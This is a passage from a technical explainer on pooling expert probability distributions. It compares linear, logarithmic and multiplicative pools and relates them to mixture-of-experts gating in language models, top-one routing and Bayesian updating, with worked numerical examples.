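exp(Σ wᵢ zᵢ(y)) = Π exp(zᵢ(y))^wᵢ = Π Zᵢ^wᵢ × Π pᵢ(y)^wᵢ

The factor Π Zᵢ^wᵢ is the same for every outcome, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total. What remains is the renormalized product of the experts' probabilities with exponents wᵢ:

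softmax(Σ wᵢ zᵢ) = logarithmic pool of softmax(z₁), …, softmax(zₙ)

In the running example, the experts' logits are (1.79, 1.10, 0) and (0, 1.10, 1.79). Their average is about (0.90, 1.10, 0.90), with exponentials of 2.45, 3 and 2.45, so the softmax is (0.31, 0.38, 0.31), which is the logarithmic pool from the first section. Adding the logits instead of averaging them gives exponentials of 6, 9 and 6, which normalize to the multiplicative pool, (0.29, 0.43, 0.29).

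The identity holds only if each expert's weight is the same for every outcome, as a gate's weights are. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) proves the equal-weight case for a network with parallel branches. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls averaging log-odds perhaps the most natural way to understand the logarithmic pool, and shows that the rule becomes a plain geometric mean when forecasts are written as odds. For example, forecasts of 15:9:1 and 15:1:4 for three outcomes pool to 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* interprets the pool economically, as a sum of utilities given by log probabilities.

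### Averaging before or after the softmax

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) compared the two orders of averaging in language models, which predict the next word from the text before it. The models were recurrent networks, the standard design before transformers. A recurrent network turns the preceding text into a context vector h of d numbers. Each word x has an embedding wₓ, also a vector of d numbers, and the word's logit is the dot product h·wₓ.

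Their two designs each compute several context vectors hₖ and a gate weight πₖ for each of them. A mixture of softmaxes turns every context vector into a distribution and then averages the distributions. A mixture of contexts averages the vectors and applies the softmax once:

mixture of softmaxes: P = Σ πₖ softmax(hₖ·w)

mixture of contexts: P = softmax(Σ πₖ hₖ·w)

The mixture of softmaxes is a linear pool. By the identity above, the mixture of contexts is a logarithmic pool.

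Yang and colleagues gave the two designs the same layer sizes and so the same number of parameters. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log probability of the actual next word; lower is better) on two standard collections of text.

| Model | Penn Treebank test perplexity | WikiText-2 test perplexity | Rank on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of softmaxes | 55.97 | 63.33 | 9,981 |
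| Mixture of contexts | 57.55 | 65.98 | 280 |
| Single softmax | 58.95 | 65.40 | 400 |

The perplexities mean that, in geometric average, the mixture of softmaxes gave the actual next word about 3% more probability than the mixture of contexts did on Penn Treebank, and about 4% more on WikiText-2. On WikiText-2 the mixture of contexts did slightly worse than an ordinary network with one softmax.

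The last column concerns a table of log probabilities with one row for each context and one column for each of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary. The rank of the table is the smallest number of basic rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. A low rank means the model's predictions can vary from context to context in only a limited number of ways.

A toy vocabulary of three words shows why averaging before the softmax keeps the rank low. With d = 1 and word embeddings 1, 0 and −1, a context h gives logits (h, 0, −h). The middle word's logit is always halfway between the other two, so the middle word can never be less likely than both of its neighbours. For two equally weighted contexts, h = 1 and h = −1, averaging before the softmax gives h = 0 and a probability of 1/3 for every word. Averaging after the softmax combines (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) into (0.38,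 0.24, 0.38), which no single context could produce.

The same happens with longer vectors. An average of context vectors is another vector of d numbers, so the rank of the logits cannot exceed d, and the softmax's normalization can add at most one. The mixture of contexts used embeddings of 280 numbers, and its measured rank was 280. The mixture of softmaxes used embeddings of the same length, but its rank came close to the maximum of 10,000. The limit does not apply to it because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not a linear function of the vectors.

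Several other results support rank as the explanation. Increasing the number of softmaxes from 3 to 15 raised the rank from 6,467 to 9,981 and lowered the perplexity from 58.62 to 55.97. Going from 15 to 20 left the rank unchanged and made the perplexity slightly worse. A mixture of softmaxes did not help in models that predict single characters, where the vocabulary is too small for rank to be a constraint. Training with the mixture took two to three times as long in most settings.

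The mixture of contexts collapses into a single softmax because its components share one set of word embeddings. If each of K experts had its own embeddings, their averaged logits could have a rank of up to K times d, so these results do not show that logarithmic pooling in general has low rank. The experiments are also old and small. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight language models, reports that its larger model uses vectors of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The limit on rank still exists at that size, but it is about 25 times as high as in the 2017 experiment, and the gap in perplexity may not carry over.

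### Mixture layers inside transformers

A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network normalizes the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. In a sparse mixture-of-experts layer, a router selects a few experts for each token, and the layer adds their outputs together. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the sum covers only the selected experts:

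layer output = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is a vector inside the network, not a distribution over outcomes, although this formula looks like the 1991 one for soft gating. Yang and colleagues made the same point about an influential early version, the sparsely gated layer of Shazeer and colleagues (2017). They write that it is not a standard mixture of experts despite its name, and class it with mixtures of contexts because it mixes vectors before the softmax.

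Soft gating in these layers is therefore not linear pooling. One practical difference is that a single expert can veto a token, which it can't do in a linear pool. If the experts' outputs add up before the softmax, one expert can lower a token's logit enough to make the token very unlikely, whatever the other contributes.

The logarithmic pool is closer, and in one idealized case it is exact. Consider the last layer of the network, and suppose that no normalization follows it. Let r be the residual stream without the routed experts' contribution, vᵢ the output of expert i, and W the matrix that produces the logits. If the gate values sum to one, then:

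W(r + Σ gᵢ vᵢ) = Σ gᵢ W(r + vᵢ)

Each W(r + vᵢ) contains the logits the network would produce if it used expert i alone at full weight. The network's prediction is therefore the logarithmic pool of these single-expert predictions, with the gate values as exponents.

Real networks depart from this case in several ways. First, their gate values need not sum to one. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* covers softmax and sigmoid gates (a sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1), with or without rescaling the selected values to sum to one. If the selected values sum to 0.8, the prediction that the network would make with no routed expert gets the remaining exponent of 0.2. If they sum to 1.5, that prediction gets an exponent of −0.5, and no standard pooling rule allows a negative weight.

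Normalization changes the exponents again. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Suppose two experts, each with a gate value of ½, would lead to final vectors of (2, 0) and (0, 2) if used alone. Each vector has a root-mean-square size of 1.41, while their average, (1, 1), has a size of 1. After normalization, the combined logits are 0.71 times the first expert's logits plus 0.71 times the second's. The exponents sum to 1.41, so the result lies between the logarithmic and the multiplicative pool. In general, the exponents sum to more than one unless the vectors point in the same direction, in which case they sum to one, so disagreement between the experts sharpens the prediction. The exponents depend on the experts' own outputs, which classical pooling rules do not allow.

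In any layer before the last, the experts' outputs pass through further nonlinear layers. Suppose a later unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If one expert sends it 1 and another sends it −1, the unit's outputs for the separate experts are 1 and 0, which average ½, but the unit receives the average input of 0 and returns 0. Even if we define an expert's distribution as what the whole network would predict with that expert alone, two pairs of experts could have the same distributions and lead to different combined predictions, because the network combines their vectors and not their distributions. A mixture layer in the middle of a transformer is therefore not a pooling rule, although it resembles logarithmic pooling more than linear pooling.

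### The gates of two current models

The larger of the DeepSeek-V4 models has 384 routed experts in each mixture layer and uses six of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the router scores an expert with the square root of the softplus function, where softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ). Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, used a sigmoid, and V4 keeps V3's settings wherever the technical report does not mention a change. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) quotes the V3 formula, which divides each selected expert's score by the sum of the selected scores. Together these give:

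gᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ, where sᵢ = √softplus(uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the router's raw score for expert i, and the sum covers the selected experts. A separate load-balancing correction affects which experts the router selects but not their weights.

These weights are much more even than those of a softmax. If the router selected two experts with raw numbers of 4 and 0, the V4 formula would give them weights of about 0.71 and 0.29, while a softmax would give 0.98 and 0.02. In the first three mixture layers, a fixed function of the token's identity chooses the experts.

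The six weights sum to one, but every token also passes through one shared expert. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that in such designs the gate applies only to the routed experts, so the total weight over all experts exceeds one. V4 also replaces the single residual stream with four parallel ones and adds the layer's output to each, scaled by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the input.

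Another open model departs further from averaging logits. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 16 of 896 routed experts for each token. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running such layers efficiently, the layer sums the routed experts' outputs, weighted by sigmoid scores rescaled to sum to one, applies RMSNorm to the result, and then adds the output of the shared experts. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis lists the same kind of router, rescaling and normalization in K3's released configuration.

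Because RMSNorm divides by the size of the vector, multiplying all 16 weights by the same number would change nothing, so they need not sum to one. The normalization also changes what happens when experts disagree. Suppose two equally weighted experts output (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). Their average is (0, 0.1), a small vector in the direction on which they agree. RMSNorm scales it up to (0, 1.41), as large as the output of two experts in full agreement, whereas averaging logits would leave it small.

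### A logarithmic pool of whole models

DeepSeek-V4 does involve logarithmic pooling of actual distributions, but in its training and not in its layers. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single student model to imitate them. The training objective is a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the student's distribution q is from each teacher's distribution pᵢ:

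Σ wᵢ KL(q ‖ pᵢ), where KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

For a single next-token prediction, and with weights that sum to one, this rearranges to:

Σ wᵢ KL(q ‖ pᵢ) = KL(q ‖ logarithmic pool) + log(1/Z)

The student cannot change log(1/Z), so it does best by matching the logarithmic pool of its teachers. If the experts in the running example were the teachers, with equal weights, the best student would predict (0.31, 0.38, 0.31), and the objective would still be 0.236, which is also the gain in Hinton's guarantee. The derivations in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* show that reversing the order to KL(pᵢ ‖ q) would make the linear pool the best student.

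This is the target the formula defines, which a real student only approximates. DeepSeek also writes that the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task, such as the mathematics model for mathematical reasoning. If training gave all the weight to one teacher for each kind of task, the pool would reduce to that teacher's distribution, and the student would learn to imitate a dictatorship in which the input determines the dictator.

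## Top-one routing as a dictatorship that depends on the input

A top-one router computes a score for each expert from the input and uses only the expert with the highest score. In the running example, the result is either expert 1's (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or expert 2's (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). With aᵢ(x) for the score of expert i, the rule is:

p(y) = pₖ(y), where k is the expert with the largest score aₖ(x)

The scores depend only on the input x, so for a given x the same expert determines the result whatever distributions the experts report. This makes the rule a dictatorship for each input, though the dictator may change from one input to another.

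### The limit of a softmax gate

A soft gate turns into a top-one router as its temperature falls to zero. The temperature τ is a positive number that divides the scores before the softmax:

gᵢ(x) = exp(aᵢ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ(x)/τ)

Let Δ be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, gives a bound on the weight that n experts leave to everyone but the winner:

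total weight of the other experts ≤ (n − 1) exp(−Δ/τ)

If expert 1's score is 2.2 higher than expert 2's, a temperature of 1 gives expert 2 a weight of about 0.1. The linear pool is then (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) and the logarithmic pool is (0.54, 0.33, 0.13). At a temperature of 0.4, expert 2's weight is 0.004, the linear pool is (0.598, 0.300, 0.102) and the logarithmic pool is (0.598, 0.301, 0.101). Both pools approach expert 1's distribution as the temperature falls.

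The logarithmic pool reaches this limit only if the losing expert assigns no zeros. If expert 2 assigned probability zero to outcome a, the pool would do the same at every positive temperature, whereas top-one routing would return expert 1's 0.6.

When the top two scores tie, neither pool approaches top-one routing as the temperature falls. The softmax splits the weight equally at every temperature, so the linear pool stays at (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), which a top-one router cannot return. When the scores nearly tie, the pools approach top-one routing slowly. At temperature τ, two experts both keep at least 10% of the weight if their scores differ by less than about 2.2τ. If the differences were spread evenly between −5 and 5, this would cover 44% of inputs at a temperature of 1 and 4.4% at 0.1. But if nearly every input had a difference of 0.01, a temperature of 0.1 would still leave weights of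 about 0.52 and 0.48 almost everywhere. Rastegar finds that the gap in average squared error between soft and hard routing depends on both the temperature and how much input probability lies near the ties.

Training can produce the same effect at a fixed temperature, since multiplying all the scores by ten is the same as dividing the temperature by ten. Nowlan and Hinton's trained gates were near this limit, giving one expert a weight close to one on most inputs.

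### Constant, random and top-k selection

A constant dictatorship ignores the input. *LLMRouter* (2026), which describes a common software framework for routers that choose among language models, includes such baselines. One always picks the largest model, another the smallest, and a third the model with the best rating from past comparisons.

A random dictatorship picks the expert by lottery, whatever the input. In the earlier photograph example, the two experts' probabilities for outcome a are 0.8 and 0.2, so a fair lottery between them gives an average of 0.5 both by day and by night. A router that uses expert 1 by day and expert 2 by night also uses each expert half the time, but its probability for outcome a is 0.8 in both conditions.

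Adding noise to the scores makes a top-one router choose its expert at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) analyses such a router and shows that these probabilities change smoothly with the scores. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, the router never chooses an expert whose score is 1 or more below the best. With two experts and a gap of 0.5, it chooses the lower-scoring one 12.5% of the time.

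Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a softmax over the selected scores sets the weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 with k = 2 give weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0. If the experts output distributions and the system averages them with these weights, the result is a linear pool of the selected experts. With k = 1, the selected expert's weight is exactly one.

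### Routers that choose a whole model

Some systems route each query to one of several complete language models. The outcome y is then the entire response. If the router picks one model and that model writes the response alone, every possible response has the probability that the chosen model gives it, so the system is exactly an input-dependent dictatorship.

*LLMRouter* groups methods of this kind as "single-turn" routers, which stop after choosing one model. One such router learns a numerical representation of each query and each model and picks the model that best matches the query. Another fine-tunes a language model to write out the name of the model to use. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a router that scores each model by combining its predicted performance with its cost. The router sends the query to the model with the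 highest score, which may not be the one with the best predicted performance.

The comparison with a dictatorship fails when a system uses more than one model per query. *LLMRouter* also covers a method that splits a query into parts, routes each part separately and combines the answers. Other methods evaluate one model's response before deciding whether to try another, which *Federate the Router* (2026) distinguishes from committing to a single model. Suppose a system queries expert 1 first, accepts a or b, and uses expert 2's answer if expert 1 answers c. Expert 1 answers c 10% of the time, so the final probabilities are 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61 for a, 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33 for b, and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for c. Both experts give c a probability of at least 0.1, so the system is not a dictatorship, and no weighted average of the two experts could produce its output.

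### Top-one layers inside a network

Top-one selection in transformers began as a simplification of a layer by Shazeer and colleagues (2017), which sent each token to several experts. They had conjectured that a router must compare at least two experts to learn. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) used only one expert per token, and its router still learned.

The difficulty they had to avoid is that training adjusts a router by measuring how small changes in its scores affect the output. If the selected expert always had a weight of exactly one, small changes would have no effect until the selection switched, and the router would get no signal. Fedus and colleagues therefore compute the softmax over all the experts before selecting, and multiply the chosen expert's output by its gate value:

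layer output = gₖ(x) Eₖ(x)

This is no longer a dictatorship, even in the idealized last layer of the previous section. There, a gate value of 0.6 would give the prediction made without any routed expert an exponent of 0.4. The losing experts' scores also affect the gate value, because they appear in the softmax's denominator.

Each expert in a Switch layer can process only a fixed number of tokens from a batch, and any excess tokens skip the layer without being processed by an expert. Fedus and colleagues report that this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens. Whether a given token skips the layer depends on the other tokens in the batch, and a pooling rule for a single input cannot represent that dependence.

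The main advantage of using one expert was speed. With 128 experts and the tightest limit on tokens per expert, the Switch model reached a set level of quality in 62.8 hours, while a two-expert model took 80.1 hours on the same hardware. With the loosest limit, the two-expert model was slightly faster, taking 68.7 hours compared with 72.8 for the Switch model.

### How many experts current models select

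Most recent open-weight models select several experts per token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues models released up to late November 2026. The 2026 entries that give a count list between 4 and 22 routed experts, often with a shared expert as well. The one exception is ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model from Zyphra.

| Model | Year | Routed experts per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
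| Switch Transformer | 2021 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| ZAYA1-8B | 2026 | 1 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2026 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4, both sizes | 2026 | 6 | 1 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 2026 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 16 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, vision-language version | 2026 | 22 | 1 |

The counts for the DeepSeek and Kimi models also appear in *DeepSeek-V4* and *Kimi K3*. Meta states that Llama 4 Maverick sends each token to the shared expert and to one of 128 routed experts. PyTorch's *MetaShuffling Accelerating Llama 4 MoE Inference* calls this top-one selection and reports that the smaller Scout model has 16 routed experts. The layer's output still includes contributions from two experts, so "top-one" describes only the router.

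ZAYA1-8B is closer to a dictatorship because it has no shared expert. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), selecting one expert worked better with its router than selecting more for the same amount of computation. Zyphra hypothesizes that the router is unusually certain of its choice, which leaves little for further experts to add. An earlier report on the base model, *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), notes that the layer multiplies each expert's output by its routing probability, so a confident router would give extra experts little influence anyway. As in the zero-temperature limit, when one weight is already close to one, dropping the others changes little.

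Raschka counts 40 top-one layers in ZAYA1-8B, with attention layers in between. Each layer selects an expert separately, so even with top-one routing, a next-token prediction comes from a chain of 40 selected experts rather than from one expert. None of these experts has its own distribution over tokens.

### Switching experts in the middle of a sequence

A router that selects an expert separately for each token can produce results that no single expert would. For example, two experts might model two-token sequences in which each token is A or B. Expert 1 gives AA and BB a probability of one half each, so its second token always repeats the first. Expert 2 gives AB and BA a probability of one half each, so its second token always differs from the first. Both experts give A a marginal probability of one half at each position.

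Now suppose the router uses expert 1 for the first token, which is A or B with equal probability. If that token is A, the router uses expert 1 again, which repeats it. If it is B, the router uses expert 2, which changes it to A. The system therefore produces AA and BA half the time each, and the second token is always A.

The result is a coherent joint distribution, because multiplying a proper distribution for the first token by a proper distribution for the second token given the first always yields probabilities that sum to one. But the system violates local unanimity, since its second token is always A, while both experts gave that event a probability of one half. Its only possible sequences are AA, which expert 2 gave a probability of zero, and BA, which expert 1 gave a probability of zero.

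The router's other options show where the certainty comes from. The first token can come from either expert, since they agree about it:

| Expert used after A | Expert used after B | Possible sequences | Probability that the second token is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | AA, BB | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | AA, BA | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | AB, BB | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | AB, BA | 1/2 |

The experts' distributions are the same in every row, so only the router's choices can explain the differences. The effect grows with sequence length. If expert 1 always repeats the previous token and expert 2 always changes it, both give A a marginal probability of one half at every position, yet a router that chooses between them at each step can determine every token after the first.

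A linear pool of whole sequences cannot do this. With any fixed weights, the second token is still A with probability one half, and equal weights give each of the four sequences probability one quarter. The logarithmic pool does not exist here, because every sequence has probability zero under one of the experts. A router that chooses one model per query also leaves the second token's probability of A at one half, because the same expert produces both tokens.

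The system's certainty is warranted if the second token really is always A. In that case the router has learned a pattern that neither expert had learned, much as the gate in the photograph example had learned which expert to rely on by day. If the router picked up its pattern by accident, the system's prediction is certain even though neither expert provides any evidence for it.

### Jumps at the boundary between experts

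A top-one router divides the inputs into regions, one for each expert, and the output can jump where two regions meet. Suppose a small change of input moves the difference between two experts' scores from 0.001 to −0.001. Top-one routing replaces the first expert's distribution, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with the second's, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so the probability of a falls by 0.5. A soft gate with a temperature of 1 lowers it by only 0.00025.

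Top-k routing also has boundaries, but the output jumps less at them. At a tie for last place among the selected experts, the expert that drops out and the one that replaces it have equal weights. That weight is the smallest of k weights that sum to one, so it is at most 1/k. With four selected experts, the layer's output jumps by at most a quarter of the difference between the two experts' outputs, while a top-one layer with a weight of one jumps by the full difference. A Switch layer jumps by at most half the difference, because two experts that tie for first place in a softmax have weights of at most one half each.

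Tran Huu and colleagues measured a jump in a small image classifier with 32 experts per mixture layer, four of them active. They moved an input across a boundary in ever smaller steps, and the difference in output did not shrink to zero. They chose an input with a large jump, so the test shows that jumps occur but not how common large ones are. They also proved that a randomly drifting input will eventually reach a boundary, and that the first one it reaches will almost certainly be a tie between just two experts. Their formal classification assumes at least two active experts, but a two-way tie has the same geometry when only one is active.

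How much this matters depends partly on the margin between the scores of the selected and unselected experts, and partly on how much the experts disagree near a routing boundary. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the same error in a token's representation leaves the selection unchanged when the margin is large but can change it near a boundary. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) points out that a boundary does little harm if the experts on either side give similar outputs. In its experiments, trained models often had stable routing, and changes in routing reduced their accuracy only slightly.

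Tran Huu and colleagues also tested a way to remove the jumps. It adds experts whose scores fall just short of selection, with weights that rise from zero as the scores approach the threshold. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, it lowered test perplexity from 35.52 to 34.35, using on average 2.5 experts per token instead of 2. A version that used the smoothing in training but ended with ordinary top-two routing, and so kept the jumps, reached 34.62. Most of the gain therefore came from easier training.

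### Whether "dictatorship" is a fair name

Dietrich and List call the rule that puts all the weight on one person an "expert rule" or a "dictatorship". They add that we would not normally want collective probabilities to depend on a single individual. Both names refer to the same formula, but "expert rule" suggests deference to someone who knows the subject, while "dictatorship" suggests power without justification.

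"Dictatorship" correctly describes how the result depends on the experts' opinions. When the router picks expert 1, the system returns expert 1's report of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), whether expert 2 reports (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) or (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The output would be the same even if a hundred other experts agreed with expert 2. The rule would still be a dictatorship even if expert 1's competence justified it.

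The argument against calling this a dictatorship is that the selected expert determines the output only for the current input, and the router selects it. The router can choose a different expert for the next query, or even the next token. In the two-token example, neither expert would have made the second token certain, but the router did so by alternating between them. A better comparison might be a committee whose chair appoints one member to decide each question, in which case the chair, if anyone, would be the dictator.

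For any single prediction, however, a top-one router can only choose among the experts' distributions. Both experts in the running example give b a probability of 0.3, so no choice of expert can change it. The router can override the experts' agreement on an event's probability only when the event depends on more than one of its choices.

The name is also inaccurate if the router's choice depends on the experts' distributions, as with the confidence-based gate described earlier. The router still returns one expert's distribution unchanged, but no expert is a dictator even for a fixed input, because the router could switch from any expert to another whose distribution was more confident.

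## Updating on evidence before or after combining

More evidence may arrive after the experts have made their predictions. Suppose the three outcomes in the running example, a, b and c, are diagnoses. Expert 1 gives them probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), expert 2 gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and then a blood test comes back positive. The test is positive for 80% of patients with a and for 20% of patients with b or c, so the likelihoods of the result are (0.8, 0.2, 0.2). Both experts accept these likelihoods.

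Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. For expert 1 the products are 0.48, 0.06 and 0.02. They add up to 0.56, so the updated distribution is (0.857, 0.107, 0.036). For expert 2 the products add up to 0.26, and the updated distribution is (0.308, 0.231, 0.462). The system can pool these updated distributions, or it can pool the original ones and then update the pool. With equal weights, the probability of a comes out as follows:

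| Rule | Experts update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.582 | 0.683 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.865 | 0.615 |
| Top-one routing to expert 1 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Top-one routing to expert 2 | 0.308 | 0.308 |

A rule is externally Bayesian if the two orders always agree. Writing pᴸ for a distribution p after an update on the likelihoods L, the condition on a pooling rule F is:

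F(p₁ᴸ, …, pₙᴸ) = F(p₁, …, pₙ)ᴸ

The condition must hold for all distributions without zeros and all positive likelihoods. Albert Madansky proposed it in *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. According to RAND's description, the name means that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

### What goes wrong when the order matters

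If the order changes the answer, whoever controls the timing has some control over it. Dietrich and List point out that someone could steer the group by disclosing information at the right moment. Group members can also exploit the order. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, cite Howard Raiffa's examples of people who try to gain influence by insisting that the group count their opinions before the result of an experiment is known.

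The group can also lose money. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, extend the standard betting arguments for Bayes' rule from individuals to groups, and the linear pool in the table shows how such an argument works. Before the test, the pool gives a positive result a probability of 0.41, and it gives diagnosis a a probability of 0.683 if the result is positive. The group should therefore accept these two bets:

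- It pays 0.683 for a ticket that pays 1 if the diagnosis is a, with a full refund if the test is negative.
- It pays 0.041 for a ticket that pays 0.1 if the test is positive.

If the test is negative, the group gets its refund and loses the 0.041. If the test is positive, the experts update, the pool's probability for a becomes 0.582, and the group is willing to sell the first ticket back at that price. It loses 0.101 on that ticket and gains 0.059 on the other, so it ends up about 0.04 poorer whether the test is positive or negative.

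### Why the logarithmic pool passes

The proof takes one line. Let mᵢ be the probability that expert i gave to the evidence, which is the sum of pᵢ(y)L(y) over all outcomes (0.56 and 0.26 in the example). Expert i's updated probability for y is pᵢ(y)L(y)/mᵢ, so pooling the updated distributions gives

Π [pᵢ(y) L(y) / mᵢ]^wᵢ ∝ Π pᵢ(y)^wᵢ × L(y)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The factors mᵢ are the same for every outcome, so they disappear when the pool rescales its probabilities. If the exponents sum to one, the last factor is simply L(y), and the right-hand side is the original pool after an update on L.

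The same line shows what happens with other exponents. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) makes this substitution and concludes that the exponents of a plain product must sum to one. If they sum to s and the experts update before combining, the system counts the evidence s times. In the multiplicative pool of two experts, the likelihoods become (0.64, 0.04, 0.04), so a test that should favour a over b by 4 to 1 favours it by 16 to 1. Dividing averaged logits by a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect, because it doubles every exponent.

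A dictatorship passes because its pooling step changes nothing. The same is true of top-one routing as long as the router keeps its choice.

*LLM-Prior* (2025), which pools prior distributions generated by language models, chooses the logarithmic pool mainly because it is externally Bayesian and describes it as the only such rule. That description is too strong. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved the claim only under certain regularity conditions. According to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey of pooling rules for continuous quantities, the key condition is that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome, apart from the rescaling. Faria and Smith call even a weaker form of this condition, which lets the formula differ between outcomes, strong and rather arbitrary.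 The weaker form admits pools with a fixed extra factor for each outcome, and with negative exponents, as long as the exponents sum to one.

### Repairing the linear pool

The linear pool fails because its weights stay fixed while the experts update. Since pᵢ(y)L(y) equals mᵢ times expert i's updated probability, updating the linear pool gives:

L(y) Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y) = Σ wᵢ mᵢ pᵢᴸ(y)

The right-hand side is a linear pool of the updated experts in which each weight has grown or shrunk in proportion to mᵢ. The repair is therefore to multiply each weight by the probability that its expert gave to the evidence, and then to rescale. In the example, 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 and 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13, which rescale to weights of 0.683 and 0.317. The pool then gives a a probability of 0.683 × 0.857 + 0.317 × 0.308 = 0.683, the same as pooling first. (Expert 1's weight and the probability of a are equal here only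 by coincidence.)

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* describes an interpretation of the linear pool in which one of the models is correct and each weight is the probability that it is that model. Reweighting the experts on evidence is then plain Bayesian reasoning. A positive test was more than twice as probable under expert 1's distribution as under expert 2's, so it is evidence for expert 1's model as well as for diagnosis a. The new weights are calculated in the same way as the responsibilities in training a mixture of experts, but from partial evidence instead of the correct outcome. Betting markets that reweight traders by wealth can follow the same arithmetic.

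The repaired rule must keep a record of the probabilities each expert gave to past evidence. Two systems whose experts now report identical distributions may need different weights, because their experts gave different probabilities to the evidence they had already seen. A classical pooling rule takes only the current distributions as input, so it produces the same combined distribution for both systems.

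### Language models that gate by Bayes' rule

Some language models use this repair, with the text so far as the evidence. *DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a transformer in which each mixture layer has a separate expert for each domain of the training text, such as law or medicine. During training, a label on the text selects the expert. At test time, the label may be missing, or the text may belong to several domains or none. In these cases, the model multiplies each domain's prior weight by the probability that the network, using that domain's expert, assigned to the text so far. It then rescales the weights and uses them to average the experts' next-word distributions. The method adds no parameters and computes the weights only at test time.

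These weights can change quickly. If the medical expert gives each word of a text twice the probability that the legal expert does, weights that start equal reach a ratio of 1,024 to 1 after ten words. The system is still a linear pool, but it then behaves almost like a top-one router.

When the weights are updated this way, the product of the pooled token probabilities equals the average of the experts' probabilities for the whole text under the prior weights, because the other terms cancel. In the earlier two-token example, a router made the second token certain by switching experts. The Bayesian gate cannot do this, because both experts give the first token the same probability and so the weights stay equal. Averaging logits token by token is not guaranteed to match logarithmic pooling of the experts' whole-text probabilities, because the logarithmic pool lacks the marginalization property.

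The guarantee rests on the assumption that a single domain produced the whole text. If a document discusses law for 100 words and then switches to medicine, the legal expert will have a very large lead, and the medical expert may need about another 100 words to overcome it.

Branch-Train-Merge (2022), by several of the same researchers, applies the same kind of weighting to complete language models, each trained on its own domain. A 2023 successor sorts the training texts into clusters automatically and weights each model by how close the current text is to that model's cluster. This resembles the earlier gate of Xu, Jordan and Hinton, which applies Bayes' rule to each expert's distribution over inputs. When another feature of the input is observed, that gate multiplies each expert's weight by the probability of the feature among that expert's own cases.

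The formula for an ordinary softmax gate does not require its weights to change in this way, though training might make them do so approximately.

### Which weights may move

A gate rereads the evidence whenever the evidence becomes part of its input, as when a user adds a sentence to a prompt. For a linear pool to be consistent, its weights must then move by Bayes' rule. The logarithmic pool needs the opposite, since its weights must not respond to the evidence at all. If the weights in the example moved to 0.683 and 0.317, the logarithmic pool of the updated experts would give a a probability of 0.740, whereas updating the original pool gives 0.643. (When the experts agree, the weights make no difference under either rule.)

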